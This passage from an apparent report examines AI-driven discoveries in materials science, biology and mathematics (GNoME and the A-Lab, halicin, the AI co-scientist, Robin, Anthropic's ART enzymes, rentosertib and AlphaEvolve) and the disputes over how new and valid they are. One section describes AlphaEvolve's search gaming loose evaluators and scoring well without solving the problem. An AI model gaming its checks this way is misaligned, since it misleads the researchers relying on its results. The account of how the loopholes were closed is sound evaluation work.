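Cheetham and Seshadri traced all ten of their randomly chosen entries to known structures. Ten is a small sample. If a tenth of the entries had new structure types, a random ten would still include none of them about a third of the time. A known structure with a new combination of elements can also count as a new compound, as Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledged. They called one of the ten predictions impressive but considered many of the others trivial variations.

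Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which in their field implies a use. *Nature* reports that DeepMind had identified 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries. They replied that the examples in DeepMind's paper contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

### Objections to the A-Lab's results

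Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London led a detailed re-examination of the A-Lab's X-ray data. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They found problems with 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and some had several:

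| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model missed so much of the pattern that it was meaningless | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how this kind of error arises. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel on separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21°, but the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggests that the two metals are mixed randomly. The unit's edge is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom should have an edge of about 4.203 Å, which is the value in the A-Lab's file. Chemists have studied such mixtures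 for years.

Sometimes the A-Lab's X-ray scans couldn't have shown whether a compound was ordered. The ordered version of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differs from the known disordered one mainly by a peak at 9.3°, but the scans started at 10°. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that their ordering would hardly show up in any scan. The compound containing them is one of five related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

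Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of its targets as predicted, but other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The most convincing of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound whose yield the planner had improved.

Their re-analysis had limits too. They had to recover the data from published graphs, and they didn't claim their fits were definitive. But anyone who announces a new compound has to rule out known compounds, so an equally good fit with them is enough to undermine the claim.

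### The replies and the correction of 2026

The A-Lab team soon conceded that the system fell short of human standards, but maintained that it was a quick way to show that a substance could be made. In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. The re-analysis, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 compounds and left four inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 out of 57 targets, or 63%.

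The corrected paper counts a target as made if either the ordered or a partly disordered version forms, and it acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. Under that definition, the A-Lab could have succeeded with Mg₃NiO₄ without discovering anything. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected the definition because ordering can change a compound's magnetic and electrical properties. The two groups also still disagree about the data. The A-Lab team says that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, while Leeman and colleagues matched many of the same patterns to known compounds.

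The correction settles the dispute over novelty largely in the critics' favour. Its remaining claim is that the A-Lab can make compounds, which is more modest but still useful. Making a compound is hard even with good predictions, and only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target.

### What chemists have made

DeepMind's best evidence for GNoME's predictions comes from crystals made by other laboratories. GNoME's training data came from a 2021 snapshot of the ICSD, so later discoveries give a partial test of its predictions. In slides for Google DeepMind, Aykol (2024) counts 736 predicted structures that experimenters had already made and points to new four-element chlorides made by Miura and colleagues. Leeman and colleagues agreed that such matches were a real success for the predictions.

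The 736 matches are about 0.2% of the stable list, a share that can't be treated as a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. The matches are also a biased sample, since they are all compounds that chemists wanted to make and managed to make. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, still describes a gap between the millions of predicted structures and the several hundred that experimenters had already made when the predictions were published.

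The A-Lab's record is more informative in one respect, because the team reported its failures. One of its targets also has support from another laboratory, where Yamamoto and colleagues made a compound with the composition Ba₆Ta₂Na₂V₂O₁₇. They published its structure in 2024, in a paper whose title refers to the importance of choosing the right structural model.

### Why the automated checks missed the disorder

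Several seemingly independent checks in the A-Lab's work missed disorder because they shared the assumption that crystals are ordered. The DFT calculations considered only ordered crystals. The Materials Project has no disordered entries, so it could list an ordered compound as "theoretical" even when chemists had made the disordered version long ago. The X-ray software then looked for a pattern simulated from the same ordered structure. Agreement between these steps was therefore weak evidence. This kind of failure can happen without the search exploiting its evaluator, and in a list of hundreds of thousands of candidates, even an uncommon error produces many false discoveries.

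The experiments revealed some mistakes in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, but chemists make it routinely, so the calculated energy must be wrong. This error was noticed because the target didn't form. But when a disordered compound formed instead of an ordered one, the diffraction peaks looked much as expected, and the software recorded a success.

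A better check would test the search's assumptions. Leeman and colleagues recommend comparing every X-ray pattern with those of the known compounds that could have formed, and also measuring which elements the product contains. Much of this still needs an expert, and they warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis. The A-Lab ran its experiments in 17 days, but the corrected count of what it had made took more than two years to appear.

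## Drug candidates, hypotheses and enzymes found with AI

Disputes over AI in biology have mostly been about how new and useful the results were, and less often about whether the experiments were right, because biologists rarely have one measurement that decides most of the argument. A molecule that kills bacteria in a dish may also harm the patient, and a hypothesis that an experiment confirms may have been in the literature for years. In the case of the A-Lab, by contrast, chemists could settle much of the argument by re-examining its X-ray patterns.

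### Antibiotics, from halicin to designed molecules

An inexpensive first test of a possible antibiotic is to add it to a dish of bacteria and see whether they still grow. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 2,335 molecules this way on the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 5% stopped its growth. They then trained a neural network on the results and used it to score 6,111 compounds that other researchers had developed or studied as drugs.

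Of the 99 compounds the network scored highest, 51 stopped bacterial growth in the laboratory, compared with 2 of the 63 it scored lowest. The researchers themselves then chose from the hits, looking for a compound that differed from known antibiotics and seemed unlikely to be toxic. They settled on a former diabetes drug candidate, which they named halicin. In mice it worked against *Clostridioides difficile* and a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. *E. coli* developed no resistance to it in 30 days. Halicin seems to disrupt the flow of protons that bacteria use to make energy, which is unusual for an antibiotic.

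Halicin was a known molecule, so the discovery was a new use for it. A chemist might also have had some reason to try it, because it has a nitro group, like the old antibiotic metronidazole. The same MIT laboratory later looked for antibiotics among molecules that nobody had made. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar, Valeri and colleagues (2025) used generative models to build molecules piece by piece, then scored them with networks like the one used to find halicin.

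For gonorrhoea, the team first searched millions of chemical fragments for one with promising activity, then generated about 7 million molecules that contained it. Filters reduced these to about 1,000. The researchers tried to order 80 of them from chemical suppliers, who could make only two. One of them, NG1, killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea bacteria and reduced the infection in mice. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and hospital infections, the models generated more than 29 million molecules without a starting fragment. The team selected about 90 and obtained 22, six of which worked against the bacteria in lab dishes. The best, DN1, reduced a skin infection with a resistant strain in mice.

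Seven of the 24 compounds were active, which is a high success rate for new molecules, but the 24 don't include any that chemists couldn't make. The 78 gonorrhoea candidates that no supplier could deliver remain untested, like most of GNoME's list. The two best compounds had not been tested in people when the paper appeared, and results in mice are a poor guide to the right dose for a patient or to rare side effects.

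### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Researchers can test an antibiotic by checking whether it kills bacteria. A hypothesis is harder to evaluate because someone has to judge whether it is new as well as whether it is true. In February 2025, Google tried to separate these questions by giving an AI system a problem that biologists had solved, but whose solution they had not yet published.

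*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which consists of several agents that run Google's Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise or combine them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the winners gain rating points, as in chess. Because the ranking agent is also a language model, a high rating means only that the model prefers the hypothesis.

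The problem came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. They study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and stretches of DNA that are found in bacteria and spread using phages. A phage particle has a capsid, the shell that holds its DNA, and usually a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. One family of these DNA elements, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but no tails. The Imperial group kept finding identical cf-PICIs in different species and wanted to know how they got there, since tails generally fit only certain bacteria.

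The group's experiments had shown that a cf-PICI releases its capsids without tails, and that these can pick up tails from the phages of several bacterial species. The tail determines which species the finished particle can infect. Penadés wrote a short prompt with some background, and after two days the co-scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of different phages. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

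A few weeks later, New Scientist reported the main objection, which was that the co-scientist had a 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues to work from. The paper's title already stated that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The only further step needed was to suppose that the tails may come from phages of other species. New Scientist also cited a specialist who said that drugs the system had proposed for liver fibrosis were already well known to act against fibrosis.

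Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had combined them. He added that his own group had written the 2023 paper and still had not seen the answer immediately. One of the other four hypotheses was new to the group, which began working on it.

This reply is partly fair. Combining published facts is a large part of ordinary science, and a combination that the leading specialists overlooked for some time has value. But the popular comparison between two days and a decade is misleading, because much of the decade went into experiments that showed the answer was right, and the co-scientist did none of those. The Imperial group also asked only one question, whereas a round of CASP has dozens of targets. One question is too few to tell how often the top-ranked hypothesis would be wrong.

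### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, had an AI system interpret the experiments too. Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Robin*. Two of Robin's agents search and summarise the literature, and a third analyses data. People did all the laboratory work, but according to the paper, Robin produced the hypotheses, choice of experiments, analyses and figures in its main text.

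The target was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The light-sensitive cells in the eye constantly shed worn-out material, which a layer of cells behind them engulfs and digests. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer take up more. In the first tests on cultured human cells, a laboratory chemical called Y-27632 increased the uptake. Robin suggested measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on, and from the results it picked out ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin then proposed more drugs. The most promising was ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

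Y-27632 and ripasudil both block an enzyme called ROCK. FutureHouse's claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease may well be true, but it is a narrow claim to novelty. *ROCK-Isoform-Specific Polarization of Macrophages Associated with Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, by Zandi, Nakao and colleagues, had connected the enzyme with macular degeneration in 2015, and biologists routinely use Y-27632 to help cultured cells of this type grow. A specialist who wanted to stimulate these cells might have tried a ROCK inhibitor early on.

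Comparing treated cells with cells that received only the solvent shows whether the drug has an effect, but not whether Robin chooses drugs well. To find that out, the same test would have to include drugs picked by an eye specialist, much as the halicin team also tested its lowest-scoring compounds. The paper reports no tests in animals or patients, and an increase in the material that cells engulf in a dish does not show that the drug would preserve anyone's sight.

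### The enzymes that Claude's agents picked out

The co-scientist and Robin both began with a question about published work. Anthropic's biology group, formed in spring 2026, wanted to see whether agents could notice something odd in raw data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) points out that CRISPR, the basis of today's gene editing, was first noticed as a strange repeated sequence in bacterial DNA.

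The group chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of them to detect viruses, and laboratories use others as tools. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why ordinary software might miss a new kind. A typical program gathers relatives of a known enzyme and sorts them by features its developers chose beforehand, so it misses any unusual feature not on that list. A human expert would notice such a feature but can't read billions of sequences.

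Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and asked for interesting new ones, without mentioning repeats. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the discovery came when a supervising agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of an unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, noted a repeating array and called the region "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps, searched the literature and wrote a report for people to read.

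Anthropic named the discovery array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The system occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which have unusually long DNA, and has three parts: the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. Its resemblance to CRISPR is limited, because the gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and no genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins lie nearby.

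Some experimental evidence suggests that the array matters to the phage. In 2022, other researchers published measurements of all the RNA that a phage called SA1 produces while it infects staphylococci. These data show that the phage copies the array into short RNA molecules, which made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the array into *E. coli*, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the bacteria also made short RNAs from it.

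Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's announcement, updated in late October, still describes the function as unknown.

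### The dispute with the Copenhagen group

Anthropic never claimed that the enzyme itself was new. On the day of the announcement, Dasgupta reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and that, according to the company, Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the additional protein. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology*, which described it in a jumbo phage called MarsHill and also mentioned a non-coding region beside it.

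A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an Irish Times article first published in The New York Times, reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. More than a year before Anthropic's announcement, his group had also recognised the RNA array and the associated protein, with help from the same 2022 measurements that Anthropic used. The group had not published any of this work.

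However, Mestre had shared it with Claude, giving the model drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to confirm how extensively he used Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

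Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the ART system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre concedes he can't show that anyone took his work. He told CNN that training on his data was one possibility, but he now thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

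The evidence favours Mestre on priority. Shipman's statement and the documents make it likely that people knew of these systems before Claude's agents found them, although scientific credit normally goes to whoever publishes first. ART is therefore probably not a discovery beyond human capacity, even in the weakest sense of one that no person had made before.

Whether Claude found the system independently is a separate and much harder question. Yoon and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The session transcripts show the agent reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats, and measurements inside Mythos 5, the Claude model that the agents ran on, found signals that respond to repeated DNA. Both make it plausible that the model can spot such an array, but neither rules out that something in its training made this region seem worth examining. The source could have been public, since the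 2021 paper could have pointed a model trained on it to the region next to the enzyme.

Human guidance would be easier to rule out than a leak of Mestre's drafts. The New York Times noted that Anthropic had not described its exact prompts. Outsiders could judge the prompts if Anthropic released them with the full transcripts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, observed that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Their expertise could have shaped the choice of enzymes, the five examples and the decision about which of the 20 reports to pursue. Ruling out a leak would require searching the training data for the drafts, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word about what the data contains.

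Biologists have always worried about being scooped, and a company that sells research tools while running its own laboratory gives them a new reason to. It competes with its customers, who can't easily check what happens to their unpublished results. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering such results. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, but the problem remains if those companies also do research. A mathematician had just raised a similar concern about OpenAI.

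### Rentosertib and the time a trial takes

Drugs designed with better software still need trials in patients. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known AI-designed drug to have reached that stage. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software chose the protein TNIK as the target, and generative models then proposed molecules to block it. Chemists had already made TNIK inhibitors as possible cancer drugs, but not for this disease.

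The early work was fast. Ren, Aliper and colleagues report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) that it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to having a compound ready for the formal safety studies that precede human trials. The project began around 2019, and the first results on whether the drug might help patients appeared in a journal in June 2025.

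Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues published the trial results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Side effects occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest single daily dose. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

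The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, which falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on the highest single daily dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a margin of error, roughly calculated from the two intervals, of about 130 ml either way. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with none.

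This result is encouraging for a trial of that size, but it does not yet show that the drug works. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many patients in each group. A trial would also need to treat patients for longer, because they live with the disease for years and an improvement over 12 weeks may not last. The two main trials of nintedanib, an established drug for the disease, treated 1,066 patients for 52 weeks.

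## AlphaEvolve and the search for better algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a calculation, such as long division. A computer can often test a new algorithm in seconds, while a clinical trial takes months or years to show whether a drug works. Such fast tests make algorithms well suited to a search guided by an evaluator. The best-known system that works this way is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

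### How AlphaEvolve works

Besides the evaluator, AlphaEvolve's user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that may change. The user can also add advice or research papers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

The search then runs in a loop. Software picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the chosen program. The software applies the edits and runs the new program, the evaluator scores it, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. The database keeps a variety of programs because a search that keeps only the best program so far can get stuck on small variations of it. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing on earlier attempts, the results were clearly worse.

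AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for a solution, rather than the solution itself. To pack eleven squares, for example, it could evolve a program that gets 100 seconds to improve on the best arrangement so far. One slow and expensive call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, only looked for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). It learned by trial and error, with rewards for finding methods that use fewer multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, it beat the standard method only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, needing 47 multiplications instead of 49. Davis (2025) writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because it could not extend the system to other problems.

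FunSearch followed in 2023 and introduced the loop that AlphaEvolve uses, with a language model writing the variants. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Its results included new solutions to the cap set problem, the problem of finding how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines at once and needs only thousands of samples, an improvement that Davis, who is otherwise sceptical, calls remarkable.

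### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

Computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they draw graphics or train AI models. In the schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices A and B, each of the four entries of the answer is a sum of two products, so the method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method multiplies sums of entries and reuses the results. Two of his seven products are

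p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding p and q gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. This alone saves no multiplications, but p is also used to compute the bottom right entry, and q the top left.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 ordinary multiplications with the schoolbook method. Strassen's method takes 49, because it treats each matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and uses seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

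The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with m multiplications uses mᵏ multiplications for matrices with n = 4ᵏ rows, which equals n to the power log₄ m. This exponent is log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's method and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 for the new one. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method uses 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 13.8 billion, about 12% fewer.

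Each of the 48 products in AlphaEvolve's method multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, then contributes with some weight to each of the 16 entries of the answer. Each product therefore has 3 × 16 = 48 weights, and the whole method has 2,304. The weights must satisfy 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over 15 rounds, it rewrote much of the program, for example by adding random noise and a penalty for weights that were not close to whole or half numbers. The evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. The same approach improved the records for 14 matrix sizes, but for 3×3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications.

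### Earlier and later methods for 4×4 matrices

DeepMind called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years, and the words "in this setting" matter. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂,

in which the last two products can be shared between many entries of the answer. The identity holds only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂. That is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so Winograd's method doesn't work on blocks within blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods of this kind exist.

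AlphaEvolve's method also used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Davis pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the true count could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon resolved this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which converts the method into one that uses only fractions. They relied on the fact that A × B equals (A × V) × (V⁻¹ × B) for any invertible matrix V. Every method therefore belongs to a large family of equivalent ones, and they searched AlphaEvolve's family for a member without complex numbers. They also cite an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. The title of *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm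 for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) indicates that work on the method continues.

The practical value is still doubtful, because additions take time too. The fastest version from Dumas and colleagues needs about 7n^2.792 operations in total, while a comparable version of Strassen's method needs about 5n^2.807. If both methods split the matrices all the way down to single numbers, the new one needs fewer operations only for matrices with billions of rows. Theorists already know methods with an exponent near 2.37, although these are useless in practice. AlphaEvolve answered a well-known question that people had failed to answer for decades, but the answer has little effect on how computers multiply matrices.

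### The study of 67 mathematical problems

DeepMind's first paper reported that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beaten it on about 20%. Davis complained that the paper listed only the improvements, and he was unsure how much they mattered. The most publicised one concerned the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. The proven upper limit is 868.

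Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) sets out to report every one, including those they attempted only briefly. The system matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others.

Some of the improvements are tiny. One problem concerns a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a full line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. The smallest sets previously known had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error term of at most a constant multiple of p. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found sets that replace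 the error term with −1/8. When p = 13, the set contains 697 of the grid's 2,197 points.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In a related two-dimensional problem, for example, it found only sets much larger than the known ones without hints. After the team told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon found sets nearly as small as the known ones and eventually matched the record. Nobody can give a hint like that on a problem whose answer is unknown.

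People also learned from AlphaEvolve's output. In the three-dimensional version of that problem, it produced a promising but very complicated construction. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, and their version beat both AlphaEvolve's construction and the previous record. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach but that nobody had found because identifying the right combination of standard ideas took too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. If they are right, most of its discoveries are beyond human capacity only in the weakest sense, which is that they are new. Its main advantage is that one system can work on dozens of problems. On average, each problem took at most a few hours to set up.

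Those few hours may be typical only of problems that mathematicians can state precisely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reliably moved towards valid solutions.

### How searches exploited loose evaluators

Part of that effort goes into closing loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system scored well by exploiting flaws in the set-up without solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function x² − x passes because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, yet it is −0.25 at 0.5. If negative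 values improve the score, a search will tend to find functions like this. In other experiments, the search exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

Rounding errors can open a similar loophole. Approximate methods for multiplying matrices can use fewer multiplications than exact ones. For 3×3 matrices, some approximate methods use 20, while the best known exact method uses 23. An evaluator that tolerated small errors could therefore report a false record. Novikov and colleagues prevented this by rounding every weight to the nearest whole or half number before the check, so that a method counted only if it was exactly right.

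The evaluator could test AlphaEvolve's construction of Kakeya sets for only some primes, so the team wanted a proof that it works for infinitely many. They gave the construction to Deep Think, a Gemini system that writes proofs, and checked the formula it derived for the sets' sizes against the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another DeepMind system turned the proof into Lean code. In four and five dimensions no formal check was available, so the mathematicians read the proofs themselves.

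An evaluator can also be correct but unhelpful. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score that counts the touching pairs is accurate, but it gives no credit for two cylinders that almost touch. The team got better and faster results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

### Gains that Google reports in its own computing

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, where even a small improvement saves a lot because the same code runs constantly. These are all the company's own figures:

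| Task | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Code runs 23% faster on average, and training takes 1% less time |
| FlashAttention, a routine used to run language models | 32% faster |
| Spanner, a database (2026) | 20% less extra writing to storage |

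The two figures for training are consistent if that code took up about 5% of the training time. The speedup is also a small example of AI speeding up AI research, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. The company's accounts of the engineering time saved differ. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve replaced several months of work with days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of work. Davis found the gains impressive but thought Google had given too little information for him to judge them.

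AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is short enough to understand. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine scores −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where higher is better. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 9 GB free scores about −3.7. The second machine scores lower because the job would leave it with two free processors but only 1 GB of memory, too little for most jobs to use those processors. DeepMind chose this approach over a neural network partly because engineers can read and correct such a rule. A bad rule would also do limited damage, since it only ranks machines that other software has already found able to run the job.

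AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but Novikov and colleagues say that tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the company now regularly uses the system in designing its chips.

### New results in 2026

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds on nine Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 60 to 61 by finding a pattern of acquaintances among 60 people that avoids both. To check the pattern, a program has to confirm that none of about five trillion possible groups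 of thirteen consists entirely of strangers, although it can skip most of them. The largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219.

Earlier researchers usually wrote a specialized search program for every few Ramsey numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve produced the search programs for all of these results. It also recovered the best lower bounds for every Ramsey number whose exact value is known. This is a useful test, although the language model may have been trained on descriptions of the earlier methods.

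Researchers outside Google can now test the method themselves. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems. Google has also opened AlphaEvolve itself to customers, first in a private preview and, since July 2026, generally (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025).

In November 2026, DeepMind applied a similar search to programs that no existing computer can test. Quantum computers could in principle simulate molecules that ordinary computers cannot, but today's quantum computers are too small to run the necessary programs, and ordinary computers can simulate those programs only for small cases. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, therefore replaced test runs with proofs. Teams of agents running Gemini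 4 wrote quantum programs together with Lean proofs that each program was correct and stayed within a stated limit on computing resources. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that an idea had to pass Lean's check before it entered a team's shared notebook, and that agents from each team met every four hours in a virtual conference to compare proposals.

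The resources required are measured mostly by multiplying the number of qubits, the basic units of quantum information, by the number of T gates, which are especially demanding operations. For a simulation related to nuclear fusion, the agents reduced the requirement by a factor of 11.8. The number of qubits fell only from 5,650 to 4,338, so the number of T gates must have fallen by a factor of about nine. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) reports reductions by factors of 2.49 to 290 across the tasks. The largest is for computing the arcsine, a building block of larger programs, rather than for a complete simulation.

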